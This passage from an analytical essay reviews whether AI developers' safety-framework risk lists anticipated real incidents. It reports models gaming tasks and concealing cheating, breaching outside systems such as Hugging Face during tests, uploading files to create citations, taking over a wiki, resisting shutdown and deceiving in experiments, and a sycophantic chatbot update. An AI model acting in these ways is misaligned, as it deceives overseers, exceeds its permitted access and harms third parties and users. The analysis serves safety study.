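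OpenAI could fairly defend leaving the harm off the list on the grounds that its framework is for harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, and the reported cases fall far short of this. But that defence depends on the number of people affected. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, so if one in 100,000 came to grave harm, that would be more than 9,000 people. Nobody has shown that the rate is anywhere near that high, but OpenAI couldn't have ruled it out in April 2025, because it wasn't measuring the problem before launch.

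The same question about severity applies to sexualised images of real people, which hurt one person at a time. EU legislators banned the systems that make these images while OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's lists still had no entry for this harm.

### Access to outside systems during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its models had compromised Hugging Face's systems during OpenAI's testing. Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real-world systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

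OpenAI's list included cyberattack, and its framework described part of this pathway 15 months earlier. In it, OpenAI warned that a capable, autonomous model might bypass the isolation and monitoring meant to contain it, which could compromise OpenAI's "ability to track and mitigate all other risks". OpenAI was concerned about losing oversight of its own models, and the framework contained no scenario in which a test damaged an unrelated company.

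OpenAI's monitoring also had gaps. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had focused its monitoring on internal use of its models and on major training runs, which it considered the highest risk. It did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. After the incident, it required monitoring for all evaluations with tools of models above a certain level of ability.

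This is probably best classified as a missing pathway, although someone who gives more weight to the earlier warning could call it foreseen but not prevented. Anthropic's case is harder to classify because its policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. The policy's entry for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings might cover a model that acts outside its test environment, but only if an evaluation counts as high-stakes.

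### Models that hid their cheating

In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports on unexpected behaviour by its models, the earliest from October 2025. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* describes one case in which an unreleased model, during training, produced instructions to disregard OpenAI's rules and conceal cheating on a task.

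OpenAI had foreseen this kind of behaviour but did not prevent it, although the model was still in training when it happened. Since April 2025, OpenAI's research categories had included "Undermining Safeguards", which covers deception and models colluding with the systems that oversee them. The company had promised to study the risk but had set no threshold for it.

In another of the six cases, models uploaded files to the internet so that they would have something to cite. None of OpenAI's categories describes this, so the list is missing a pathway to harm and possibly a category too. People identifying hazards in a meeting would probably not have thought of it either. The harm would usually be trivial, but it could be serious if a file contained a customer's confidential data.

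### Military use

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) mentions a reported link between Anthropic and a strike on a school in Minab during the US military campaign against Iran. When journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a strike that had reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the company's system. He said the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

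Whether the model contributed is unproven. If it did, the harm fell outside Anthropic's list, because none of the four entries covers a military customer that uses a model to help choose targets. Anthropic was aware of military harm and had earlier refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. But it dealt with military harm through limits on use and kept it out of the process that sets thresholds and safeguards.

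California's law would probably also exclude such a case, regardless of the number of deaths, because a human decision fits none of the routes to harm that the law lists.

The Future of Life Institute's index, which compares AI companies' safety practices, now covers military use. The 2026 edition has 37 indicators, including a new one on that subject and another on how companies respond to major safety incidents.

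### Whether a search would have found these hazards

There is no public sign that anyone applied HAZOP or STPA to these systems beforehand, so any answer is a judgement made with hindsight.

Analysts using STPA would quite plausibly have found the sycophancy problem. "OpenAI approves an update" is a control action, and one unsafe case is approving an update when users like replies that harm them. The analysts would then ask what feedback could correct the mistake. Thumbs-up ratings couldn't, because they measure whether people like a reply. A HAZOP team could have reached the same problem by applying "more" to "agreement", if it had thought of agreement as a parameter. FMEA looks less promising, since each change to the model seemed to work.

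But OpenAI's staff had already discussed sycophancy, and its testers had noticed something odd, so finding the hazard wasn't the main difficulty. Another analysis would have helped only if its results could delay the launch. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when it can't measure them precisely.

A systematic search would probably have found the danger to outside systems too. NOPSEMA suggests that teams look for safety measures that create new hazards, and a test of hacking ability is a safety measure. OpenAI's framework calls for evaluations with a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, which is necessary for measuring its full ability but removes one of the usual protections. A team that drew the test environment as a control structure would have had to ask who could stop the model and how quickly they would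 know something was wrong, questions that measuring the model's ability more accurately would not have raised.

With the uploaded files, by contrast, hazard analysts could have listed "the model discloses a file", but they would probably not have guessed that the model would do it to create a citation. Open-ended testing or monitoring was much more likely to reveal this.

Identifying military use required no special method. Under the ISO/IEC safety guide, assessors begin with a product's users, and Anthropic knew it had a military customer. Going further would have required studying how an officer checks the model's output, much as the hypothetical hospital team studied the nurse who approves drafts. Anthropic might not have had access to the information needed for such a study.

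### How the lists changed

The developers have also revised their lists. A company that adds a risk only after it has harmed the public is learning from accidents, while adding it earlier suggests some foresight.

| Date | Change | Developer's reason | Public evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI removes persuasion | Doesn't fit its definition of severe harm | OpenAI was already disrupting influence operations |
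| April 2025 | OpenAI moves nuclear and radiological risks to its research tier | Nobody can study nuclear weapons development fully outside a classified setting | No known case of a weapon made with AI help |
| April 2025 | OpenAI gives self-improvement its own tracked category | A distinct, new and possibly irreversible risk | No known harm |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation | Builds on its own research | Five months after the sycophancy update |
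| September 2025 | Google DeepMind extends its coverage of misalignment to models that resist shutdown | Preparing for emerging risks | Deception in experiments |
| February to July 2026 | Anthropic twice redefines its threshold for automated research | The threshold was hard to define | No known harm |
| May 2026 | OpenAI lists harmful manipulation and loss of control in its governance framework | Legal requirements | Lawsuits over chatbots; several misalignment cases, not all public |

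None of the reasons in the table is an incident. The developers cited research, law, or whether they could define and measure a risk.

Google DeepMind has the best claim to foresight on misalignment. The company says its first framework, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Version 2.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025) added deceptive alignment in February 2025, 17 months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) notes that the company added resistance to shutdown after experiments had shown some models plotting and deceiving to achieve their goals. The April 2026 revision introduced a level for stealth and situational awareness, which could help a model evade oversight.

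The manipulation entry came after the sycophancy update but doesn't clearly cover that kind of harm. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* quotes the definition, which is about capabilities that somebody "could" misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts. Nobody was misusing GPT-4o when it agreed too readily with a distressed user. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a later, broader study in which researchers measured volunteers' attitudes before and after conversations, including some where the model had no explicit instruction to manipulate. They measured both how often the model tried to manipulate people and how well it succeeded. Google DeepMind still calls the manipulation level exploratory.

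OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its risk list looks badly timed, but keeping it probably wouldn't have prevented the sycophancy problem. A sycophantic model mostly reinforces what the user already believes, so a test that measures how far the model shifts opinions could miss the danger.

OpenAI's change to how it classifies nuclear risk is a clearer example of a company judging a risk by how easily the company can study it. OpenAI moved the risk to a lower tier because of classified information and physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material. It did not conclude that a nuclear attack would be less severe, and it still researches the risk and trains its models to refuse dangerous requests.

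When OpenAI brought harmful manipulation back in the governance framework, it defined the risk mainly through influence operations, election interference and similar campaigns. The definition doesn't mention psychological harm to an individual user. OpenAI also describes its approach as exploratory and prefers monitoring after release over testing before it.

OpenAI responded to sycophancy mostly by changing its tests. It added sycophancy to its pre-launch checks, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced published evaluations for emotional reliance and mental health. By the company's own measurements, an October 2025 update reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. A year later, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around five values that include human agency, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent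 at center of updated AI model guidelines*. A developer can therefore learn from an incident without adding to its list of severe risks, so the list alone does not show all the changes a developer has made in response to incidents.

The incidents of 2026 may lead OpenAI to change its framework. In August, OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and its findings about Astra as reasons for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It promised to combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment, but gave no date and did not say whether it would add risks to the framework's list. Anthropic's August report still had no separate threat model for cyberattack.

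### What the incident record leaves out

Outsiders can classify only the incidents they hear about. The Business Times relays a Reuters report that OpenAI knew its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring of 2026 but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI said the activity didn't amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The company acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties made them public. It also cautions that its six reports describe individual cases and are not evidence of how often models misbehave.

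Counting entries in incident databases can also mislead, because a staff reorganisation gets the same weight as a death. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards has an entry about one such reorganisation, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), with a summary that software wrote from press coverage. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports that OpenAI denies disbanding the team.

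For similar reasons, the four cases can't be used to estimate a rate. They were included because companies, journalists or litigants documented them, which is more likely when a well-known company is involved and the victims' families can afford to sue. Even if most of the four involve pathways or categories missing from the lists, most AI incidents may not.

Hindsight makes this evidence look stronger than it is. Once people know that an update made a chatbot sycophantic, the thumbs-up score seems an obvious cause, but before the launch it was one of many small changes, most of which did no harm. The testers' comments are better evidence that someone could have foreseen the problem, because the testers made them before the launch. But OpenAI chose which comments to include in its account after it knew what had happened. A fairer test would use a dated register of all the hazards a team had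 considered, including those it rejected, so that outsiders could count the team's false alarms as well as its successes.

An incident record also omits disasters that safeguards prevented. OpenAI measured Astra's hacking ability before release and strengthened its protections, but if these work, there may be no event to record. Suppose a listed catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year without safeguards and a 0.2% chance with them. The chance of five years without the catastrophe is then about 90% without safeguards (0.98^5) and 99% with them (0.998^5). Five such years would therefore be very weak evidence that the safeguards worked, and equally weak evidence that the risk didn't belong on the list.

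The cases also don't directly test the claim that a few domains contain nearly all of the catastrophic risk, because none of them reached OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. They are better evidence of how companies handle smaller harms and near misses. Incident records can't cover catastrophes that have never happened. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its framework that new risks may require significant safeguards against harms "that have never been realized". For those harms, outsiders can examine only how a developer searched for risks and why it rejected some of them.
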